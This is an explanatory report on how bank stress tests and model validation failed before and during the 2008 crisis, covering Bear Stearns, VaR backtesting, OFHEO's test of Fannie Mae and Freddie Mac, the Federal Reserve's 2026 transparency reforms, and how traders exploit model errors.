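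The consequences for banks are limited. Poor work may count against a bank when the ECB assesses its governance, and this could raise its Pillar 2 requirement, the binding extra capital that supervisors set for each bank. The exercise will not change Pillar 2 guidance, the further capital that supervisors expect but do not strictly require. The FSA and CEBS had also kept results from feeding directly into capital. There is a good case for this, since a bank that expected to have to hold more capital for every weakness it found would find fewer. But it also means that much of what the exercise achieves depends on the bank's managers and on what ECB (2026), the press release on the results, calls the "ongoing supervisory dialogue".

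### Did anyone change a decision?

None of these supervisors' texts cites a study of whether reverse stress tests changed what banks did. In 2009 the Basel Committee wrote that some banks had reported success in using the tests to identify concentrations of risk and other vulnerabilities. It named no bank, and a bank can identify a concentration without reducing it. The ECB's 2026 results describe how well banks built scenarios and what they would do in a crisis, but don't mention any bank that sold a business, changed its lending or found new funding because of the test.

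KPMG's experience is one reason to doubt that many did. KPMG says large banks often have capable economists whose work doesn't reach the people responsible for risk and strategy, and smaller banks often have no such analysts.

British supervisors required banks to run these tests from December 2010, while few other European supervisors did. Researchers should be able to get better evidence by checking whether British banks then reduced the exposures named in their own scenarios faster than similar banks elsewhere did. Banks generally don't publish those scenarios, so the supervisors who hold them would have to make the comparison themselves or share the records.

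## Why did checks inside firms miss the losses of 2007 and 2008?

Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, failed in March 2008 even though it employed people to check its models and its supervisors met with its risk managers every month. In the week of March 10, rumors spread that the firm was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing their loans. On March 14, JPMorgan channeled emergency funding from the Federal Reserve to the firm, and two days later JPMorgan announced that it would buy Bear Stearns.

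Bear Stearns held a large amount of mortgage securities, bonds whose payments come from pools of home loans. Its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, so a 3% fall in their value would have wiped out nearly all the equity. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had supervised the whole group since November 2005 under a voluntary program for large investment banks. The SEC's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, reviewed that supervision in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). It hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor, who relied heavily on SEC staff's notes from meetings with the firm. The audit didn't try to determine why the firm collapsed, but it describes the firm's model validation in some detail.

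### Validation at Bear Stearns

Effective challenge needs incentives, competence and influence, and competence was the clearest gap. In 2006 the firm's risk managers specialized in pricing exotic derivatives (contracts with unusual terms) and validating the models for them, while the business was moving further into mortgages. Someone who can check an option-pricing formula doesn't necessarily know why homeowners stop paying. Kyle concluded that the risk managers' skills did not fit the business well, and that they would have found it hard to argue for more attention to defaults in the mortgage models. They were also persistently short of staff.

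Validators sat at the same desk as modelers and traders, which may have weakened the validators' incentive to find faults. Kyle thought this could help the groups communicate but could also make the validators less independent, in fact and in appearance. A validator who rejects a model has to keep working beside the person who built it. Seating alone is weak evidence, though, because a validator can sit among traders and still earn a bonus for finding faults.

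The validators also seem to have had little influence over what traders did. Kyle inferred that traders priced mortgage securities mostly from recent trades and hedged them with their own models, not the ones the risk managers were reviewing. Suppose that in a trader's model, a mortgage bond loses $40,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point that interest rates rise. The trader bets against government bonds to gain $40,000 from the same rise, and believes the position is safe. If the bond loses $50,000 in the risk managers' model, the position still loses $10,000 by their estimate.

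The firm calculated VaR with the risk managers' models, so the SEC received a measure of risk that differed from the risk the traders thought they were taking. Kyle concluded that the firm used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risk. Even if the validators had corrected every error in the VaR model, the firm's trades might therefore have stayed the same.

Key risk managers left when the firm most needed to rethink its mortgage models, so it lost both expertise and people senior enough to win an argument. Kyle also noted communication difficulties and called them a possible sign that a risk manager had been telling traders to take less risk. If so, someone at the firm was willing to challenge the traders but lacked the power to prevail.

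In Kyle's view, Bear Stearns should have reviewed its mortgage models before the crisis in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) broke out in February 2007. The review was still unfinished when the firm collapsed 13 months later, and its traders had kept trading in the meantime. The OCC had advised national banks not to use untested models, but Bear Stearns was not a national bank.

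### The mortgage scenarios

When Bear Stearns applied to join the SEC's program in 2005, its list of stress scenarios included some that it had proposed but not yet put into use. Most of these concerned home mortgages and assumed a rise in credit spreads, the extra yield that investors demand for holding a risky bond instead of a government bond. When spreads rise, the bond's price falls. If a $1 billion portfolio loses 4% of its value for each percentage-point rise in spreads, a two-point rise costs $80 million. The scenarios would have filled a gap in the firm's VaR models, which left out this risk for prime and near-prime mortgages without government-backed guarantees.

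Kyle found no document showing that anyone ran these scenarios, or discussed them with the SEC again, before 2007. That doesn't prove that nobody ran them. But to calculate the losses usefully, the firm needed a model of how house prices, credit scores and late payments affect spreads, and its models don't seem to have included those factors in 2005.

Bear Stearns also had a warning from its own business. The SEC's *Risk Management Reviews of Consolidated Supervised Entities* (2006), a series of staff memos, recorded problems at US subprime lenders in April 2006. In June the staff noted that Bear Stearns' British subprime lender, Rooftop Mortgages, had lost money on the riskiest parts of two mortgage securities because loans it had made only about a year earlier were performing extremely poorly. According to Kyle, SEC staff had identified exactly the kind of risk that became the US subprime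 crisis, but did not press the firm to add a subprime collapse to its scenarios.

Toward the end of 2007, Bear Stearns added falling house prices and a scenario for a housing-led recession to its mortgage models. By then it had reported $570 million of losses in July alone and held large amounts of mortgage assets that it could hardly sell. The new scenario could help it choose hedges but came too late to keep it from buying those assets.

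### A firm that met its requirements

The supervisor's tests did not flag Bear Stearns either. By the firm's figures, its capital ratio stayed above the program's 10% benchmark throughout, including the week it collapsed. It had to hold $5 billion in cash and easily sold assets, and it held as much as $21 billion in early March 2008.

The SEC's liquidity test required a firm to be able to survive for a year without unsecured loans, for which the borrower pledges no collateral. The test assumed that lenders who held good collateral would keep lending, since they could sell it if the firm failed to repay. In March 2008 many of them stopped anyway. A firm with $20 billion in cash and $100 billion borrowed overnight against good bonds would run out of cash by the next day if lenders refused to renew a fifth of those loans, unless it could sell $20 billion of bonds at once.

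Bear Stearns' own analysis was more realistic. It tracked cash coming in and going out over 60 days, which is closer to how long a funding crisis takes to develop, and it did not assume that secured loans would always be available. It did count on existing credit lines, but the firm planned to stop counting those that lenders had not committed to. From November 2006, the firm tried to arrange committed secured loans in advance. The SEC Office of Inspector General took this as a sign that the firm had partly foreseen the crisis.

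The firm understood at least some of its risks. The people managing its cash had questioned a weak official assumption more than a year before the firm failed, and they had acted on their doubts. But their response increased the firm's reliance on secured loans, the kind that ran out in March 2008. The auditors also thought that lenders might have stayed if the firm had had more capital, which better cash forecasts would not have provided.

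### The SEC division's reply

The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the program, called the audit fundamentally flawed in comments printed with it. The division said that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or asked Bear Stearns' managers about critical points, and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff. It also said that the staff memos he relied on were informal notes, not conclusions.

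The division also disputed the account of model validation. It said that Bear Stearns had presented three completed model reviews in September 2006 and had reviewed its mortgage models from then on. The head of model validation resigned in early 2007, and the firm hired a successor that September. Until then, the risk managers for each product line took over the mortgage models, and the division said the work was unaffected.

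That answers part of the criticism, since someone was reviewing mortgage models before the crisis. But by the division's own account, the firm had no head of validation for several months while the mortgage market was collapsing. The division also accepted the auditors' recommendation that firms' reviews be independent, thorough and timely. Outsiders who haven't seen the reviews can't easily judge how good they were.

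On pricing, the division pointed out that accounting rules give recent market prices priority over a model's estimates. This is a fair defense of how the traders valued securities that were still trading, but Kyle was concerned about what happens when there is too little trading to set a price and a firm needs a model that somebody has already checked.

The division's broadest argument was that almost nobody in banking had foreseen such a fall in housing. It compared its liquidity standard to a levee built ten feet high, when international rules required eight, and then hit by a 15-foot storm surge. SEC chairman Christopher Cox added that banks' models across the country had left out a mortgage collapse severe enough to bring down Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The auditors had not claimed that Bear Stearns' scenarios were worse than its competitors'. Still, the checks failed at many firms,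 which suggests that better seating and staffing at one of them might not have been enough.

The public can't check some of the evidence. Inspector General David Kotz deleted 136 references before releasing the audit, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Naked Capitalism's *SEC’s Cox Censors Report on Bear Collapse* (2008). He did so at the division's request, and a senator briefly put the full text online. Several deletions fall in the pages on model review, so the public version gives some of Kyle's conclusions without the facts behind them. The blog post *SEC Audit Report on Bear Stearns* doubts that the deleted material would add anything useful, and agrees more with the division than with the auditors.

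### How a bad VaR model passes its backtest

Most large trading firms also ran the Basel Committee's backtest of 99% VaR, a statistical check on their models that didn't depend on anyone's position or seniority. A bank passes the backtest with up to four exceptions in 250 days.

Let p be the true probability that a day's loss exceeds the VaR. If days are independent, the probability of passing is

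P(at most 4) = Σ C(250, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Suppose the bank reports a 99% VaR that really covers only 97% of days, so p is 0.03. The five terms are about 0.0005, 0.004, 0.015, 0.038 and 0.072, which add up to 0.128. A model with three times the intended rate of exceptions therefore passes about 13% of the time, or roughly one year in eight.

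| Days the "99%" VaR really covers | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 96% | 10 | 3% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A stricter test would catch more bad models but also fail more good ones. If the test allowed at most two exceptions, the 97% model would pass only 2% of the time, but an accurate model would fail 46% of the time. The Basel Committee also kept the penalty moderate. More exceptions raise the multiplier on VaR in the capital formula from 3 to at most 4. A bank reaches the maximum at ten exceptions, so 30 exceptions would not raise the multiplier further, although the bank's supervisor could demand a better model.

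The calculation assumes that exceptions are spread evenly over time, which is wrong in a crisis. Suppose a bank's losses exceed its VaR on 0.2% of days in calm years and 8% of days in a crisis year. Over eight calm years and one crisis year, the bank should expect 24 exceptions, close to the 22.5 expected from a perfectly accurate model. It has a better than 99% chance of passing in all eight calm years, but should expect about 20 exceptions in the crisis year, when it most needs a good estimate.

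### The record of exceptions

*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) examined daily results at six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks' VaR forecasts were generally too high, so losses exceeded them less often than they should have. But the losses that did exceed VaR came in clusters, and some were far larger than the forecast. The banks' models had trouble predicting when markets would become more volatile.

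Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, found that Canada's six largest commercial banks were even more cautious. Over 7,354 trading days, the banks should have had about 74 exceptions but had only two.

Neither result is what we would expect if banks simply lowered their VaR estimates to save capital. Banks may report a high VaR to avoid the embarrassment and extra scrutiny that exceptions bring. Pérignon, Deng and Wang also suggested that when banks added up their risks, they underestimated how much gains in one business tend to offset losses in another. Trading income can also include fees, which make a loss less likely but are not covered by the VaR model. An analyst who saw two exceptions when 74 were expected might reasonably have thought that the banks had plenty of room for error.

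*A VAR, VAR better thing?*, Campbell's article in the trade magazine *Risk*, reported that exceptions surged in the third quarter of 2007. The consultancy McKinsey later wrote that many banks had more than 30 in 2007 and 2008, instead of the normal three to five. *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing* (Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti, 2017) cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the average bank had no exceptions from December 2003 to April 2007 and six from June 2007 to March 2008.

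Most exceptions come nowhere near ruining a bank, because the Basel rules required capital of at least three times a ten-day VaR. That is about 9.5 times the one-day figure if risk grows with the square root of time. A bank holding capital equal only to its VaR would have come close to bankruptcy six times, as Gao and his co-authors say.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared several large banks' forecasts with simple challenger models that they fitted to the banks' own trading revenues. One type, GARCH, raises its forecast of volatility after large gains or losses and lowers it after quiet days. The banks' VaR was highly conservative before the crisis, but during the crisis it produced too many exceptions, and they came in clusters. The GARCH models had fewer exceptions in the crisis and no clustering. O'Brien and Szerszen reported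 in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017) that the banks' VaR became too conservative again afterward. Tran, Gilder and Joseph, in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, also found that seven banks tended to overstate VaR between 2001 and 2014, and that GARCH models with fat-tailed distributions did better in the crisis.

A bank could easily have run such a challenger, because it needs only a list of daily trading results. But banks had little reason to, because the backtest counts exceptions regardless of when they happen. *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009), a summary of research at North Carolina State University, reports that regulators' tests could not detect a VaR that failed to respond to large market swings. A supervisor should worry more if a bank's four exceptions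 in a year all fall in one week than if they are spread over the year, but the bank passes the backtest either way.

### Why calm data reassure

Many firms estimated VaR by historical simulation, which applies past market moves to a firm's current holdings and looks at the worst results. In February 2006 SEC staff reported that many of the firms they supervised used four years of data, and that the volatile days of September 2001 had just dropped out of that period. VaR generally fell as a result, even if a firm hadn't changed its holdings.

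Four years contain about 1,000 trading days, so a 99% VaR based on them is roughly the tenth-worst daily loss. Suppose 12 days from September 2001 would each cost a trading desk more than $3 million today, while the tenth-worst loss on all the other days is $2 million. The VaR is above $3 million while those 12 days are in the data and falls to $2 million when quiet days replace them. A desk with a VaR limit of $3 million can then hold 50% more of the same assets, and its risk report will still show it within the limit.

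According to the same memo, most firms expected to raise their risk limits that year because their capital had grown. By August, staff had reported that VaR fell at most firms over the previous month. Some of that decline may reflect smaller positions, and the memos don't show how much each firm's trading grew because its VaR was low. But lower estimates and higher limits both allowed traders to take larger positions, just as subprime lenders were getting into trouble.

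A GARCH model would not have solved this problem. It raises its volatility forecasts quickly when markets become volatile, but it also lowers them quickly when markets are calm, so it could have made 2006 look even safer. Its advantage begins only after the first big losses, which is too late for a firm holding assets that nobody will buy.

Stress tests can use older or invented events, and the firms in the SEC's program generally had one based on the market turmoil of late 1998. That episode was a poor guide to the effects of a nationwide fall in US house prices. The test could also make products that hadn't existed in 1998 seem safer than they were, because someone had to guess how they would have behaved.

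### Did skeptical firms lose less?

A backtest counts only the losses that a firm records, so its results depend on how the firm values what it owns. Suppose a bank holds a mortgage security that rarely trades and keeps it on the books at face value. As long as it does, the bank reports no losses on the security, its VaR model measures no volatility, and the backtest shows no exceptions.

Checks inside firms missed losses on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many mortgage securities and pay investors in a fixed order. Investors in the super-senior tranche are paid first, so they lose money only after all the other investors have lost everything. Banks kept large amounts of these tranches because they looked almost riskless.

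In November 2007, supervisors from the United States and four European countries interviewed managers at 11 large financial firms to find out why some were losing much more than others. They published their findings in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). Firms that did better through the end of 2007 had rigorous ways of valuing complex securities before the trouble began. They doubted the securities' credit ratings and employed people who could assess the underlying loans. Some spotted the main risks as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still affordable.

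These firms were also more likely to test their valuations by selling a small part of a holding. Suppose a firm values $1 billion of super-senior tranches at face value, then sells $10 million of them and gets only $9.2 million. It loses $800,000 but learns that the rest may be worth about $79 million less than its books show. The struggling firms generally lacked suitable valuation models of their own. They kept these tranches at or near face value even as the mortgages behind them deteriorated and buyers disappeared.

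Many of those firms had relied on the rating agencies, so they shared the agencies' error about how mortgages default together. Agreement with the rating, or with competitors who used it, was therefore little reassurance. Suppose a tranche loses money only if more than 10 of 100 mortgage securities default, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting. If defaults are independent, the tranche has about a 1.1% chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump, and each security has a 30% chance of defaulting in a slump and a 2.2% chance otherwise. Each security's overall chance of defaulting is still about 5%, but the tranche now has a 10% chance of losing money. The Senior Supervisors Group found that struggling firms often kept using correlations from better times. Some also assumed that a top-rated CDO tranche would be as stable as a top-rated corporate bond,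 although CDO tranches had little price history.

The comparison supports the view that independent challenge reduced losses, but it can't show by how much. The supervisors did not name the firms or publish each one's losses alongside its practices. They formed their judgments after the losses appeared, when it is easy to see good management at the firms that did well. The better firms also shared information more widely and controlled their borrowing more tightly, so skeptical valuation may explain only part of their advantage. The largest factor was how many super-senior tranches a firm had chosen to keep, and some firms had recognized the extra risks and accepted them.

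Skepticism may also have been easier for firms with less to lose. A firm that cuts the value of these tranches by 8% records a loss of $80 million if it holds $1 billion of them, but $3.2 billion if it holds $40 billion. Managers at the firm with the larger holding have a much stronger incentive to believe the rating. Still, the better firms had set up their valuation processes before the crisis, so they can't simply have become skeptical once they knew the losses would be manageable.

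The supervisors published their findings on March 6, 2008, and called them an interim assessment. They wrote that all 11 firms had managed to obtain adequate funding during the turmoil up to the end of 2007. Eight days after publication, Bear Stearns needed emergency money.

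## Why did the official stress test pass Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac?

The mortgage collapse that banks' models left out also ruined Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, even though their regulator had run a stress test on them every quarter for six years. The companies buy home loans from lenders, keep some, and bundle others into securities, promising to pay the investors if borrowers default. In June 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgages.

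The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade designing the test, which took effect in the third quarter of 2002. That year the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded, in a paper that Fannie Mae published, that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters of the test, usually by a wide margin, though Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had barely met the standard in 2003. On September 6, 2008, the government judged both insolvent and put them into conservatorship, taking control while they kept operating. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

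In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the main part of the test to find out what had gone wrong. They studied 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business and caused most of their losses.

### How the test worked

A 1992 law required OFHEO to make sure that each company held enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions in housing and interest rates. Each company also had to hold 30% more than that amount to cover bad management and operational failures.

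OFHEO first modeled how likely a loan was each quarter to default or be repaid early. The default part used the loan's age, the original loan-to-value ratio, whether the borrower was an investor, and whether the borrower had passed up chances to refinance at a much lower rate. It also used the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth, which OFHEO estimated from regional house prices.

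The scenario came from a real regional slump. The law required OFHEO to find the worst losses on loans made over at least two years in adjoining states that together had at least 5% of the US population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and adjusted its model to produce comparable losses. It then assumed that house prices everywhere would move as they did from 1984 to 1993 in the census region that includes Texas. It ran the test once with rising interest rates and once with falling ones, and the worse result set the requirement.

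The stress test subtracted the fees that the companies earned for their guarantees from their losses. Suppose a company guarantees $1 billion of loans for 0.2% a year, and the loans last five years on average. Ignoring interest, it collects $10 million in fees. If 4% of the loans default and it loses 25% of each, its losses are also $10 million, and the test requires no capital. If 5.8% default, it loses $14.5 million and needs $4.5 million of capital, or 0.45% of the loans. The 1992 law set the same percentage as the minimum capital for guarantees, regardless of the stress test's result. A modest rise in forecast defaults could therefore take a company from needing no capital under the test to needing more than the minimum.

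### Errors in the default model

OFHEO estimated its model on loans made from 1979 to 1997 and never re-estimated it. To see how much this mattered, Frame and colleagues ran the original equations with the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so wrong assumptions about those two variables could not explain a bad forecast.

The model's forecasts were only slightly too low between 2002 and 2006, but they were far too low during the crisis. The actual two-year default rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and reached 2.5% in 2008, four to five times the model's forecast, which stayed near 0.5%.

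The economists had no access to the companies' own records, so they used a commercial database that identified the companies' loans. When they fitted OFHEO's equations to the database's records for 1994 to 2000, they got estimates very close to OFHEO's. The different data are therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

They then re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using the latest seven years of data. This roughly halved the forecast errors after 2006. The estimated effect of down payments changed the most. In data from before 2000, a borrower who started out owing more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one who started out owing less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, that borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

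The model re-estimated on a seven-year window forecast more defaults than OFHEO's original throughout 2000 to 2008. The window could easily have made the model worse, because dropping old downturns from the data often makes a model too optimistic, as it did with VaR in 2006. By early 2006 the window covered only years in which national house prices had been rising, whereas OFHEO's original data included the regional slump of the 1980s. Recent changes in how borrowers behaved must therefore have outweighed the loss of the older records.

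Finally, Frame and colleagues added credit scores, whether borrowers had documented their incomes, and local unemployment, and replaced regional house prices with county ones. This version predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but forecast too many defaults from 2008 to 2010. Most of the improvement came from unemployment and county house prices, while credit scores and documentation added little. This suggests that leaving out local economic trouble hurt the original model's accuracy more than leaving out careless lending did. But OFHEO's scenario specified only house prices and interest rates, so a regulator using the fuller model would also have had to assume a path for unemployment.

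### Errors in the scenario

House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in OFHEO's scenario, but by almost 18% in the actual bust, as measured by the regulator's national index.

The timing was also wrong. In OFHEO's scenario, prices rose by about 2% over the first ten quarters before they began to fall, but borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. If prices rise by 2%, a $200,000 house bought with a $180,000 loan is worth $204,000, and a borrower who loses their job can sell it and repay the loan. If the 11% fall comes first, the house is worth $178,000 and the sale would not cover the debt. By the time prices fell in OFHEO's scenario, many borrowers would have paid down their loans or refinanced.

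To measure the effect of the scenario, the economists reran all three models with the actual path of prices after 2006. The table shows when estimated losses first exceeded the 0.45% minimum.

| Default model | Shortfall with OFHEO's price path | Shortfall with the actual price path | Estimated loss in late 2008, OFHEO's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% of loans |
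| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 | 3.7% |

With the original model and scenario, the warning came in the quarter when the companies failed. Correcting either the model or the scenario would have moved it forward by three quarters or so. Correcting both would have moved it to the end of 2006, almost two years before the conservatorships. (One passage of the paper puts a shortfall as early as that year's third quarter.)

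Using the actual price path raised the ten-year default forecasts by about 2 percentage points. Re-estimating the model raised them by 1 to 3 points up to 2006 and by about 6 points at the end of 2008. Assuming the companies held about $3.9 trillion of these loans, the original model's estimated loss in late 2008 was about $20 billion and the fullest model's was about $144 billion, even under OFHEO's mild scenario.

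Frame and colleagues warned against condemning a stress test just because events turned out worse than its scenario. A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail, but the capital needed might cost more than the added stability was worth. National house prices had never fallen so far in the period the indices covered, and the credit rating agencies missed the danger too. Frame and colleagues did think it fair to criticize the assumption that prices would rise for ten quarters. That seems right, because OFHEO could have seen without foresight that a stress scenario should stress recently made loans.

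The corrected versions benefit from hindsight to different degrees. Nobody in 2006 could have used the actual price path, since most of it hadn't happened yet. Researchers knew about the extra variables, but the economists chose them after seeing the crisis, and few lenders had recorded credit scores when OFHEO first estimated its model. Re-estimation needed the least hindsight, because a regulator can do it on a schedule without knowing what is about to go wrong. But the economists counted a default only once the foreclosure was complete, and dated it to the borrower's last payment. If their re-estimates for 2007 included foreclosures that finished later, a regulator would have received the warning somewhat later than the table suggests.

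### Loans that the test could not count

Even the best version of the test implied that the companies could have survived the same housing bust with no capital at all if it had come two years earlier. Frame and colleagues did not find this plausible, because the companies' lending standards had loosened only modestly over those two years.

They blamed the assumption of no new business. OFHEO tested only the loans a company already had, as if the company would buy no more mortgages. But more than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, when house prices were near their peak. By late 2008, the fullest model estimated losses of almost 6% on loans from each of those years, compared with about 1.4% on loans from 2004. A test at the end of 2005 could not have included the 2006 and 2007 loans, however good its default model was.

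Adding future loans to the test would have required OFHEO to guess how many the companies would buy and how risky they would be. Congress's auditors had advised against it in 2002, calling such assumptions "inherently speculative". They were, but assuming no new loans was also a guess, and it was certain to be wrong for two companies that bought mortgages every day. OFHEO could have run the test with several volumes of new loans without making any of them the official forecast.

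An earlier warning might not have changed much. By late 2006 the companies already owned or guaranteed many of the loans that later caused them to fail. OFHEO would have had to make them raise a lot of capital quickly, charge higher fees or buy fewer mortgages. Frame and colleagues noted that the resulting shortage of credit could have made the crisis worse.

OFHEO also lacked the influence that effective challenge requires. Congress approved its budget every year, and the two companies spent more than $170 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, the agency's initial 2005 budget barred it from spending the money until its director was replaced.

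### A model that anyone could read

The 1992 law required OFHEO to seek public comment on the test, publish it, and describe it in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO printed every equation and parameter in the *Federal Register*. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", partly because the companies needed to predict their own capital requirements.

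Frame and colleagues think this made OFHEO reluctant to update the model, since any important change meant going through the public process again. The law allowed changes, and OFHEO made some technical amendments in December 2006. But each proposal would have given the companies and their allies in Congress another chance to object, so a regulator in OFHEO's position could reasonably decide to leave the model alone.

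Publication also let the companies see which risks the test ignored. The model didn't use credit scores, so it gave the same default forecast for two otherwise identical borrowers with scores of 620 and 780. A company could therefore earn higher fees without a higher capital requirement by buying more loans to borrowers with low scores. The reconstruction shows little sign that this happened on a large scale. Among new loans, the credit score that separated the lowest tenth of borrowers from the rest fell only from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007.

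The model was public for six years without being fixed. Outsiders could read the equations, but the companies did not release records of individual loans, so anyone checking the forecasts had to find other data. Still, the economists could rebuild the test in 2015 only because OFHEO had published it. If the equations had been secret, people might still be arguing about whether the model or the scenario had failed.

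### The Federal Reserve opens its own models

The Federal Reserve is now publishing more about the models in its own stress test of large banks. In December 2024 it announced that it would revise the test, and banking groups sued that month for more say in how it works. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and seek comment on them. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* lists equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them among the material to be published.

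The Federal Reserve Board approved the final stress test rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of them. Every year the Federal Reserve will ask for comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results when it sets the stress capital buffer, the extra capital a bank must hold because of the test. It expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

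Supporters expect outsiders to find mistakes that the Federal Reserve's own staff have missed. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that considering public feedback should make the models more effective and fair, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Banking groups also argue that a bank can plan its capital better if it understands the test. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions of the final framework had already come from public comments.

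Banks are the most likely to comment, and they have little reason to report an error that lowers their requirements. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms, joined other business associations in a long letter about the models. Correcting only the errors that banks report could make the models less cautious, as with the loan officers' one-sided complaints about the mortgage model. Independent researchers could report the other errors, but few may do so. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counted only five submissions.

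Governor Michael Barr, who cast the vote against the final rules, thinks banks will adapt to a test they know in advance. In an earlier dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would game the test, that modeling would become less conservative, and that the test would become an "ossified exercise" that gives "illusory comfort". The danger of gaming depends on how much banks adjust their holdings to suit known models, which researchers have studied in other settings.

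Barr's warning about ossification closely matches OFHEO's experience, and the first year of the new process gave it some support. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public feedback. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze requirements at outdated levels. But the freeze probably didn't make requirements too low. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since 2020. New buffers would therefore probably have been lower on average.

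The Federal Reserve has more freedom than OFHEO had because it can change its scenario every year. Its 2026 scenario has house prices falling by about 30%, compared with 11% in OFHEO's. But if it treats an ordinary re-estimation with new data as a material change that triggers public comment, its staff will have the same reason as OFHEO's to put off updating. The Federal Reserve could reduce this problem by publishing a re-estimation schedule in advance. It could also keep an unpublished challenger model and look into any bank whose results are much better under the public one.

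Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants a larger change, in which supervisors would stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would gain less from adapting to such a test, but poor results would no longer automatically require a bank to hold more capital.

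## Do traders and banks exploit the models that validators approve?

Banks can game a model by looking for assets whose risk it understates. But even honest traders who use an imperfect model to choose among many trades tend to pick the ones where the model's errors are most favorable.

### Picking the model's mistakes

Suppose a trading desk can choose among 1,000 equally profitable trades, each with a true risk of $1 million. The desk's model is right on average, but its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $200,000. The desk picks the trade with the lowest estimated risk. That trade is as risky as the others and looks safest only because the model underestimated its risk the most.

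To work out the average size of this error, let n be the number of options and s the standard deviation of the model's errors. The chance that all n errors fall below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one does. The largest error therefore averages

s × ∫ x n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The lowest error has the same average size with the opposite sign.

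| Trades to choose from | Average error on the best-rated trade | Estimated risk of that trade (true risk $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1.54s | $690,000 |
| 100 | 2.51s | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | $350,000 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as the desk searches more widely, although the model itself hasn't changed.

A validator who checks trades at random will probably miss it. If the validator examines 50 of the 1,000 trades, the model's average error on them will usually be within about $60,000 of zero, so the model will look unbiased, as it is for a trade that nobody has chosen. The sample has a 5% chance of including the trade that the desk picked, and even then that trade would typically shift the average by only $13,000. If the desk makes the ten trades that look safest, the model will estimate their combined risk at about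 $4.7 million when the true total is $10 million.

The problem is smaller if some trades really are safer than others, because the desk is then choosing partly on real differences. If the true risks also vary with standard deviation s, the average error on the trade that looks safest out of 1,000 falls from 3.24s to 2.29s, which is still large.

The validator can do better by sampling from the trades the desk actually holds and estimating their risk with a challenger model. If the challenger's errors are independent of the first model's, its estimates for those trades are right on average. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the challenger will understate the chosen trade's risk by about 2.9s, and the two models' estimates will differ by only about $65,000.

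People can also choose among models. If developers try ten defensible versions with independent errors and keep the one with the lowest risk estimate, that estimate will be too low by about 1.5 standard deviations of the errors, on average. Real versions share data and assumptions, so the underestimate is usually smaller. At JPMorgan in 2012, traders sought a model that produced lower numbers and then used it to choose new trades.

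### How JPMorgan halved its VaR

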